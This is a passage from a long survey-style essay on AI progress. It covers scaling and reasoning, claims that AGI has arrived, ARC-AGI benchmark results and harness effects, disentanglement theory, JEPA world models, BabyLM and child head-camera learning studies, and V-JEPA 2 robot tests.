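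Tools let a model do things it does badly or cannot do by itself. It can run a program, see the error message and try again, or operate ordinary software through the screen. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Teams of agents add computation in parallel. They can divide up a large task or make separate attempts at the same one. If each attempt has a probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, then

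probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give 99%. In practice the gain is smaller, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. There must also be a way to recognise the correct answer. A proof checker can find one valid proof among 500 attempts, but no comparable tool can pick out the best of 500 business plans.

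### Is this still scaling?

Whether these methods count as scaling depends on how scaling is defined. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has no term for reinforcement learning, reasoning time or tools. If the scaling hypothesis is that larger models and more text are enough, developers have stopped relying on it. Marcus wrote in February 2025 that "pure scaling" had failed and described extra reasoning time as something new to try scaling. OpenAI attributes Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

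Sutton's hypothesis is broader, and it fares much better. He named search and learning as the two methods that can use unlimited computation. Reinforcement learning is a form of learning, and trying many lines of reasoning is a form of search. Most critics had asked for something else, such as built-in symbols, world models trained on video, or new brain-like circuits. Tools do give models access to symbolic software, so supporters of hybrid systems can claim part of the credit.

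The broad hypothesis has survived partly because it is hard to refute. Nearly any successful new method will use a lot of computation, and supporters can then describe it as general. Sutskever said he wouldn't even call the move to reinforcement learning "scaling", and that it is more useful to ask whether this is the most productive way to use the computation.

### The claim that AGI is already here

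Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think the decisive step came with the language models of 2023. They compare these models to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable computer from 1945 that is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it for many kinds of calculation. Later computers were far better, but they were general in the same sense.

Their main evidence is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from the prompt. For example, a user can invent the word "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters and ask for some, even though nobody planned for this task when designing the model. They argue that a model that follows such descriptions has an unlimited range because language can describe an unlimited number of tasks. They limit the claim to information tasks that people can do, that natural language can express and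 that have measurable performance.

They also separate two kinds of criticism. They reject the first, that a real AGI must contain symbols whatever it can do, as an added requirement about how the system is built. The second, that a network without built-in symbols will fail a test, is an empirical claim that a network could refute by passing. This distinction is useful, but one of their arguments against the empirical critics is weak. They note that a neural network can learn to approximate any function that a computer can calculate, but ordinary training may not find suitable weights even when they exist, as Marcus's copying network showed.

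Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, called the claim that AGI had arrived one of a long line of premature announcements. Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist have since written in a *Nature* commentary that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", as described in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Agüera y Arcas goes further in his 2025 book. According to a summary by MIT's Poggio Lab, he argues that intelligence is prediction, whatever the predictor is made of, so language models are really intelligent. If that is right, a falling prediction loss is close to a direct measure of growing intelligence, but this conclusion rests mostly on defining intelligence as prediction.

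The leading laboratories expect AI to go well beyond human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. In February, Amodei was more cautious and said only that existing methods might be enough. These expectations are sincere enough to influence company plans, but the people who hold them have a strong financial interest in them.

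### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton accept that general methods and computation are the way forward but think that human data will not be enough. A system that imitates people can become competent at many things, but in their view it probably can't become superhuman in many important fields. They argue, for example, that a model trained on human thought from 300 years ago would have reasoned in terms of Newtonian mechanics. To get beyond it, someone had to make new hypotheses and run experiments.

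They want agents to learn over months or years, from rewards based on what actually happens. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only predict whether the cake will be good, while someone who eats it can report the result. Training that relies on the expert's prediction will never reward a recipe that is better than the expert realises. A user could still set the goal. If the goal were to learn Spanish, the reward might come from exam results.

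But a measurable reward may differ from the real goal. For example, a student can get better at Spanish exams without speaking better Spanish. Silver and Sutton suggest correcting the reward with feedback from the user, which would help with mistakes the user notices.

Silver and Sutton write in their paper that existing technology is a strong enough foundation. Sutton sounded more doubtful about language models when he spoke to Patel in September 2025, arguing that they learn to imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. The laboratories have since partly followed his and Silver's recommendation by training models heavily on the results of the models' actions. But this training happens mostly before release, and no leading model yet learns continuously over years of use.

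### Sutskever and the shortage of ideas

Sutskever's dissent carried particular weight because he had helped to establish scaling at OpenAI. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that AI was now returning to research, "just with big computers". Companies had liked pretraining because they knew that more data and computation would improve the results. But the data is finite, and he didn't believe that 100 times the scale would transform everything. He said there were now more companies than ideas. He also noted that the first experiments with transformers had used no more than 64 of the graphics chips of 2017, so showing that a new idea works may not require the largest computers.

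His main concern was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He likened models to the first student, and suspected that developers made their generalization worse by choosing practice tasks that resemble the tests they want the models to do well on.

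Evolution might explain why people learn to walk or see so efficiently, as Zador argues. Sutskever doubts that it explains mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for. He infers that people have a better general way of learning. The argument is suggestive, although these skills may reuse much older abilities. It also leads him to think of AGI differently from Agüera y Arcas. "A human being is not an AGI," he said, because people know little at first and learn on the job. He aims for a system like a brilliant 15-year-old who could learn any profession.

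Three days after the interview appeared, Sutskever softened his message, writing that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025). His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $7 billion by August 2026, and its planned product is meant to overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time (Gilad, *Investment from Nvidia and a launch date*, 2026). The company had also gained access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin computing platform (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026), so he evidently still sees a use for large computers.

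### What would count against the view

One sign that the view is wrong would be a long period in which developers used much more computation for pretraining, practice and reasoning but abilities hardly improved. Diminishing returns alone would not count against the view, because the scaling formula predicts them. In February 2025, Marcus thought such a period had begun. He pointed to Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk said it used 15 times the computation of Grok 2, but it still made basic mistakes. Marcus described the industry's progress as "mild improvements". Progress since then has been much faster than that description suggested, and Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

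Marcus's other prediction, that reasoning models would work less well in the open-ended world, is harder to dismiss. Companies were demonstrating these models mainly on mathematics and programming, where software can generate huge amounts of verified data. If gains remained confined to domains with automatic grading, general methods would have produced only specialised skills. Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of measurable results, from energy consumption to exam marks. But some of those results take a long time to measure. AlphaProof could generate 100 million proofs because a computer checked them, while a new drug still needs trials on patients. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this limits the speed of learning from physical experience, and more computation can only partly compensate for it.

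OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessor gives mixed evidence that its training methods are general. On very difficult mathematics problems, the score rose from 83% to 97.6%, but on the company's internal design tasks it rose only from 47.4% to 50%. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, the score more than doubled, from 18.1% to 41.4%. OpenAI says that it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", so some of that gain may come from practice on similar work. Improvement in jobs for which nobody had built a practice environment would be much stronger evidence that the methods are general.

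## Can systems solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

One way to tell general ability from practice is to set problems that nobody could have practised for. The ARC-AGI tests, introduced in 2019, are meant to do this and are the longest-running experiment on the question. AI systems did badly on them for five years. By November 2026 the best models had almost perfect scores on all three versions, so the argument is now about what those scores mean.

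### Puzzles nobody can study for

Chollet created the first version, ARC-AGI-1, to go with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Because developers can train a system to do well at any task they know about, he wanted tasks they don't know. Every puzzle therefore follows a different rule and comes with only a few examples. Solving the puzzles requires no language or factual knowledge, only concepts that children usually grasp before the age of four, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects hold together. The puzzles used for official scores are secret.

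*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which the solver sees a few pairs of grids, usually three, each showing an input and the correct output. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the output for a new input. It gets two attempts, with no credit for a grid that is almost right.

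A small puzzle of this kind might have these three examples:

1. The input contains a blue shape of four cells and a red shape of two. The output is a single blue cell.
2. The input contains a blue shape of two cells and a green shape of five. The output is a single green cell.
3. The input contains three separate yellow shapes of two cells each and a red shape of five. The output is a single red cell.

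The first example fits many rules, including "always answer blue". The second example excludes that rule but still allows "answer with the most common colour". In the third, yellow is more common than red, by six cells to five, yet the answer is red. The remaining simple rule is to answer with the colour of the largest single shape. If the new input has four grey shapes of three cells each and an orange shape of seven, the answer is orange, although there are more grey cells. As with Marcus's copying network, the difficulty is choosing the rule that a person would choose.

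### From 20% to near saturation

The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Language models grew enormously over the next few years, but this hardly improved their scores. Even in March 2026, the newest models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they had to answer without reasoning first.

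Progress came from methods that adapt to each puzzle. In 2024 a competition entry reached 53.5% by briefly training a network on each puzzle's examples before answering. That December, ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at two settings. One used six attempts per puzzle and the other used 1,024, with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports scores of 76% at the lower setting and 88% at the higher one. For comparison, two people who tried the original secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while the average online worker in a separate study solved 77% of a public set.

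Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, put o3's cost at $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at about $12 per puzzle. They attribute the saving largely to running fewer attempts in parallel. This history is evidence against relying only on larger models and more text, but it fits well with Sutton's broader claim about search and learning.

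ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025, kept the format but made the puzzles harder. Many require several steps, or a rule that changes with the context. People need about five minutes for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the earlier version. Each puzzle was solved by at least two people, but the average tester solved only 60% of them. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* describes the results of the first reasoning models tested on it as "common and complete failure".

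Scores soon rose. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%, at $13.62 per puzzle. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

Much smaller systems also caught up. The annual competition limits how much computation each entry can use. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its best score on the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. But people build these entries specifically for the competition. The 2025 winners trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, according to Vahdati and colleagues. So a program can evidently do very well on ARC-AGI-2 and still be as narrow as AlphaGo.

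### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaced puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it has to find out what the actions do, guess what counts as winning, and use what it learned in one level to get through the next.

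Of these games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test companies' models and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics by design. To check that the games differed from each other, the designers looked at whether one program could solve two of them and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

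About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. People can therefore solve 100% of the games in the sense that some testers completed each one, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, let h be the number of actions taken by a middling human among those who completed it, and let a be the number taken by the AI. Then:

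level score = [ min(1.15, h / a) ]²

If the human baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 40, the level score is (20/40)² = 25%. The square punishes blind trial and error heavily, and the limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose an AI matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth:

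game score = (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 47%

A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15, or 67%. The final score is the average of all the game scores.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the leading models, 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the next models, which did no better. They failed in ways that critics of deep learning would have predicted. They often identified what an action did but failed to work out what it was for. They also confused new games with old ones. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted its moves. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions even though it misinterpreted a click as teleporting its character. It never recovered from this mistake on the second level,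 which required pushing shapes into matching places.

### What the model is allowed to remember

Some of the failure, however, came from the harness that connected the models to the games. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. It keeps any notes a model writes in its replies but discards the private reasoning behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most about 40 screens at one character per cell.

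OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights that had led to them, so it had to work out the game afresh at every turn, much like the students in Patel's saxophone lesson, who have only their predecessors' notes. OpenAI then kept the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, which summarises the model's history when it gets too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

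ARC Prize initially defended its common interface as the fairest way to compare models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether OpenAI's model had used an older interface without features that Claude's already had. In September, ARC Prize began to report a second result from what it calls the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

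| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 versus $26,000, because Astra didn't have to keep repeating its work.

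In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although these scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. The correction is right, but the headline overstates the harness's role. With the same two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, so most of the difference between it and Astra must come from the model.

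The Provider Adapter also contains no advice about the games. Other harnesses do, and they show why ARC Prize is cautious. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% across all the public games for a harness into which ARC Prize had built as much human knowledge as possible. A score like that mostly reflects the knowledge of the people who designed the harness. Letting a model keep its own thoughts is different, since human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to win with the Standard harness.

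### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Instead, it found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people, or more so, once they have learned how a game works.

This result bears more directly on Chollet's definition than any other in the series, because the number of actions measures how much experience a player needs. It also answers part of LeCun's complaint that machines need far more trial and error than people. The baseline was demanding because it left out people who failed to finish a level. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

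The comparison still favours the machine in one respect. Only actions count, so a model can reason at length between moves without lowering its score. The human testers had a time limit and earned a bonus for finishing games, however many moves they took, so they had little reason to think carefully before pressing a key. People are still much cheaper. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

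### Who else can do it

Google and Anthropic also had models above 97% by mid-November, but smaller models did far worse. The scores below come mainly from ARC Prize's results list, which doesn't name the harness used for each entry. The launch and July scores came from the Standard harness, before ARC Prize introduced a second one, the Provider Adapter. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 scored its 100% with the Provider Adapter. In its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize says only that the remaining results come from one harness or the other.

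| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Harness for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | 0.5% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% | not listed |
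| October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% | not listed |
| November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% | not listed |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% | not listed |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% | not listed |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% | Provider Adapter |

In early 2026, Vahdati and colleagues found that systems of every kind did two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and worse again on a preview of ARC-AGI-3. They concluded that all existing approaches were fundamentally weak at combining familiar ideas in new ways. That drop has since disappeared for the leading models, but it is as large as ever for many smaller models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, does better than the average human tester on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scores almost nothing on the ARC-AGI-3 games.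 The harness may be part of the reason, but a high score on the puzzles clearly doesn't guarantee that a model can learn an unfamiliar game.

### Generalization or preparation?

Chollet and colleagues think that training on similar puzzles inflated scores on the first two versions. Models receive each grid as a set of numbers, and ARC Prize's instructions don't mention the test's name or colours. Yet while reasoning about a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours the test normally uses for those numbers. It must have learned this colour code in training.

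The secret puzzles don't fully protect against such preparation. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The secret puzzles will still be new to the model, but many will resemble puzzles it has practised. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether companies had done this deliberately, or how much it had helped.

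The same thing could have happened with ARC-AGI-3, since any developer can study the public games and build thousands more like them. ARC Prize tries to keep specially prepared systems off its main leaderboard, but it can't inspect how a company trained its model. Under the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. Either a real advance or a lot of practice on similar games could explain that rise. There is no direct evidence, comparable to Gemini's colour code, that Astra had such practice. The hidden games also have different mechanics, so Astra is unlikely to have won by recalling particular solutions.

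The achievement would still be meaningful if Astra had practiced on similar games. Lake and Baroni's network needed practice on similar languages before it could learn new ones, and Astra may have a much broader version of the same ability. People also take the test after years of experience with games and puzzles.

The format of ARC-AGI-3 also limits what the result shows. Nothing in a game changes until the player acts, the mechanics are deterministic, and every level has a definite way to win. A model can therefore work out the rules exactly and plan far ahead, as Astra did in a compact notation of its own. Few jobs offer these conditions. ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI, and it gives the games' closed rules and goals as a reason for caution. It had said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

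The results refute the strong claim that neural networks can only fill in the gaps between their training examples. A leading model can now start a game it has never seen, work out the rules and the goal, and win in fewer moves than most people. It is much less certain whether the model could do the same with an unfamiliar kind of problem.

### A test that would settle it

The best evidence would come from a hidden test of a new kind, created only after the model's training had ended. The test's designers would release no examples beforehand, run the model in a harness that keeps its reasoning but contains no advice, and compare the model's first attempt with ordinary people's first attempts. Practice on similar problems could not then explain a high score.

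In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 came fairly close to testing whether systems can solve problems unlike those they were trained on, and the leading models scored below 1%. That result probably understated their ability, because the harness discarded their reasoning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, later got about 99% on the public games from models older than Astra. But they had designed their harness for games of this type, so their result wasn't a fair first attempt either.

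Models took five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, about one year on ARC-AGI-2 and six months on ARC-AGI-3. They may be generalizing better, or companies may have become quicker at preparing them for new tests. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation, and the first scores on the next version of its benchmark will matter more than the best scores a year later. If scores start near zero again and then climb quickly, models are probably still learning each kind of problem with their developers' help. If models that companies finished before its release immediately do as well as people, it will be very hard to maintain that they depend on such help.

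## What unlabelled data has and has not taught machines

Language models learned grammar, facts and much of their common sense from unlabelled text, so unsupervised learning has achieved a large part of what its supporters hoped for in 2016. It has done less well at separating the causes behind what a machine sees, learning from as little data as a child, and teaching robots to handle objects. LeCun expects world models trained on video to succeed at physical tasks where language models fail.

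### Two explanations of the same pictures

Imagine a camera that takes pictures of a room in which two things vary independently, the brightness of a lamp, z₁, and the height of a window blind, z₂. Suppose that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A program that sees only the pictures could describe the room with z₁ and z₂, but it could also use two mixtures of them:

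u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

Each mixture has a variance of ½ × (1 + 1) = 1, and their covariance is ½ × (1 − 1) = 0. For mixtures of independent bell curves, zero covariance means independence, so u₁ and u₂ have the same distribution as z₁ and z₂. On a graph, the values form a round cloud that looks the same however you turn it. However many pictures there are, they fit both descriptions equally well. The descriptions differ only when someone acts, for example by turning up the lamp by one unit, which changes z₁ alone but changes u₁ and u₂ by 0.71 each.

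Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is general. For any two or more independent variables with a continuous distribution, there are infinitely many ways to mix them all together without changing that distribution. If the cloud isn't round, the mixing has to be more complicated than a rotation. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even unlimited data would not remove the learner's need for an assumption that favours one explanation over the others.

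The team also tested six methods meant to separate causes. They ran each one at six strengths from 50 random starting points on seven sets of images, training more than 12,000 models. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the team could not identify the good models without labels. They also found no evidence that models with better-separated causes needed fewer examples to learn later tasks. Failing to find the true causes may therefore matter less in practice than the theorem implies.

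### What time and action add

The theorem applies to separate observations. A video also shows the order of events, and a robot has a record of the actions it has taken, so both offer information that separate photographs lack.

A preprint from May 2026, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proves how much time can help LeJEPA, the JEPA with a Gaussian target, in a simple case. In the proof, each of N hidden variables follows a bell curve and changes gradually, with a correlation of ρ between one moment and the next. The average squared difference between successive embeddings then cannot be lower than

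2(1 − ρ)N

and an encoder reaches this minimum only if its output is a rotated or mirrored copy of the hidden variables. With one variable and ρ = 0.9, copying the variable gives a difference of 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. A curved feature such as (z² − 1)/√2 also has a variance of 1, but its correlation from one moment to the next is only ρ² = 0.81, so the difference is 0.38. Training therefore favours the plain copy.

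The remaining rotation is the ambiguity of the lamp and the blind. It does not harm planning, because a JEPA needs only distances to plan and a rotation leaves them all unchanged, but it matters to anyone who wants to know which cause is which. *SplitJEPA* (2026) tries to separate the hidden variables that stay the same across related observations from those that change, and *DSReg* (2026) tries to recover each variable individually. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) shows when knowledge of a system's own actions is enough to identify causal mechanisms.

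The guarantee is mathematically sound, with proofs checked in the Lean language, but the same preprint proves that, within the class of worlds it considers, the guarantee holds only for a Gaussian one. Real rooms contain things with discrete states, which a Gaussian distribution can't describe, such as doors that are open or shut and cups that are on the table or on the floor.

### When a text model and an image model agree

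In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues noticed that language models and vision models represent things in more similar ways as they get larger. They conjectured that both are converging on the same picture of reality, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) derives conditions under which the hypothesis must be true.

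A JEPA trains on pairs of related inputs. Suppose one model trains on pairs of photographs and another on pairs of texts, and the pairs connect the same states of the world. Both models are then trained on the same mathematical problem in different notation. If that problem has only one best solution, apart from rotations, the models must end up with representations that differ at most by a rotation.

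In practice, the choice of pairs matters most. Two people who describe the same photograph use different words, so their descriptions share only the scene. Balestriero and LeCun call such pairs good views. Two damaged copies of one description also share its wording, so a model can match them partly by style. Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-word prediction has a similar weakness, because the beginning and end of a document share an author.

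They tested this with a text model of 109 million weights, trained on descriptions of 940 million web images but not on any images. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they found the ten most similar captions according to the text model and the ten most similar images according to DINOv2, a vision model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap expected by chance is about 1%.

| Text model | Weights | Overlap with DINOv2 |
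|---|---|---|
| JEPA with good views | 109 million | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 15.4% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 15.1% |
| Next-word prediction, same texts as the JEPA | 109 million | 11.1% |
| JEPA with damaged copies, same texts | 109 million | 8.8% |

Next-word prediction also needed 42 times as many training samples as the good-view model to reach an overlap of about 11%. Because the structure is shared, a single rotation fitted on 30,000 captioned photographs was enough to connect a vision model to a separately trained text decoder, which could then describe new photographs.

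Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, is too generous in summarising the claim as a small, well-fed model forming a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. The small model shared 1.8 of its ten neighbours with DINOv2, compared with 1.5 for Qwen. The test also measures agreement with a vision model, which doesn't enable a text encoder to write a program or answer a question about law.

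The training texts also contained visual information that ordinary text lacks, because an image captioner built on a vision model had written two of the three descriptions of each image. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun replaced the captioner's descriptions with paraphrases made from text alone, and the overlap fell from 10.7% to 6.0%. This visual information weakens the comparison with Qwen and Llama, but not the one between the three small models, which trained on the same texts. Among those three, the choice of pairs made a large difference.

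Less than two weeks after the paper appeared, *Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) gave counterexamples for JEPAs that use a Gaussian target. Suppose the world has only two scenes. An encoder that records only the scene can produce just two outputs, which fit a bell curve poorly. If it also records some of the wording, it can produce four, which fit better. In Xu's example, the better fit outweighs the added prediction error, so every optimal encoder keeps some of the wording, even with good views. Balestriero and LeCun had proved uniqueness for a simpler kind of JEPA but assumed it for the Gaussian kind. Xu's counterexamples show that this assumption can fail, but they do not contradict the proof.

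Xu's second result is more important for the dispute about language models. In a toy language, the next word depended on both the scene and the wording so far. A JEPA that captured the scene almost perfectly gave the correct word, out of two possible, a typical probability of about 51%, barely above chance. A model trained on next-word prediction gave it 68%. Ignoring the wording helps a text model agree with a vision model but makes it worse at language. When Xu made the wording irrelevant to the next word, the JEPA did slightly better.

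### A child's share of words

LeCun's text collection of 30 trillion tokens contains roughly 22 trillion words. A child hears perhaps 2 to 7 million words a year, so even in a talkative household they hear fewer than 100 million by the age of 12. A language model trained on the collection gets more than 200,000 times as many.

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much a network can learn from an amount of text realistic for a human learner. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard tracks, one with under 100 million words and one with under 10 million. A common test presents two sentences that differ in one detail and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Networks evidently don't need trillions of words to learn grammar, since GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, chose correctly about 86%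 of the time after training on 100 million words, close to the figure of about 89% for individual people.

Better training methods account for much of the progress. GPT-BERT learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track changed which words it hid as training went on. Simpler language seems to matter less. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a study of English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve models' grammar. The 2026 challenge adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

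These models still have an advantage over children, because the rules let them go through the data ten times with no limit on computation, while a child hears most sentences once. Children have other advantages, since they can see what people are talking about, ask questions and notice when an answer works. Grammar is also only part of what large models learn from their trillions of words. A collection of 100 million words doesn't contain most of the law, medicine and programming that people expect a language model to know. *A Definition of AGI* requires an AGI to have the knowledge of a well-educated adult, who has read a great deal, but far less than 22 trillion words.

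### Learning words from one child's camera

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on something closer to a child's experience. A boy in Australia wore a head-mounted camera for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of video, about 1% of the time he was awake, with 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from his parents. The network learned to give similar embeddings to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different embeddings to frames and words from different moments. The data had no labels showing which object a word referred to, so the network had to learn what "ball" meant from what tended to be in view when someone said it.

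The researchers then gave the network a word and four frames from the boy's videos. It picked the right frame 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It managed about 35% on photographs of objects on a white background, which looked quite different from the boy's home. This shows that a general learning method can pick up the meanings of some common nouns from one child's experience, without built-in knowledge of objects or of how people use words. But it doesn't show that children learn this way, because the network received written words, already separated from each other, while an infant has to find them in a stream of sound.

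Later work has used more video with similar results. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) trained networks, without any language, on 200 hours of video from one child. The best ones averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In 2024, Bria Long and colleagues released BabyView, a set of 493 hours of recordings from several families. Networks trained on it improved with more data but did worse than networks trained on curated collections, especially at vision.

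LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has received as much data through sight as the largest text collections contain. But the head-camera studies suggest that quantity isn't the main difference between the child and the machine, because a network given the same video as a child learns much less from it. Zador's explanation is that evolution gives the child a head start. Another is that the child, unlike a network trained on the recording, chooses where to look and what to pick up.

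### A million hours of video

V-JEPA 2, with its million hours of internet video and under 62 hours of robot recordings, is the largest published test of LeCun's approach to physical understanding. In two unfamiliar laboratories, Assran and colleagues compared it with Octo, a model that had learned to imitate robot movements from over a million recordings. Each model made ten attempts at each task in each laboratory, and these are the averages:

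| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

The robot did better at moving the box than at grasping it, presumably helped by the pictures of intermediate steps that people supplied for the longer task. The numbers are rough, since each comes from only 20 attempts. People also had to find a suitable camera position by trial and error, because the model was sensitive to the angle. Still, V-JEPA 2 clearly beat a model with far more robot data, which supports LeCun's claim that watching can replace a lot of practice.

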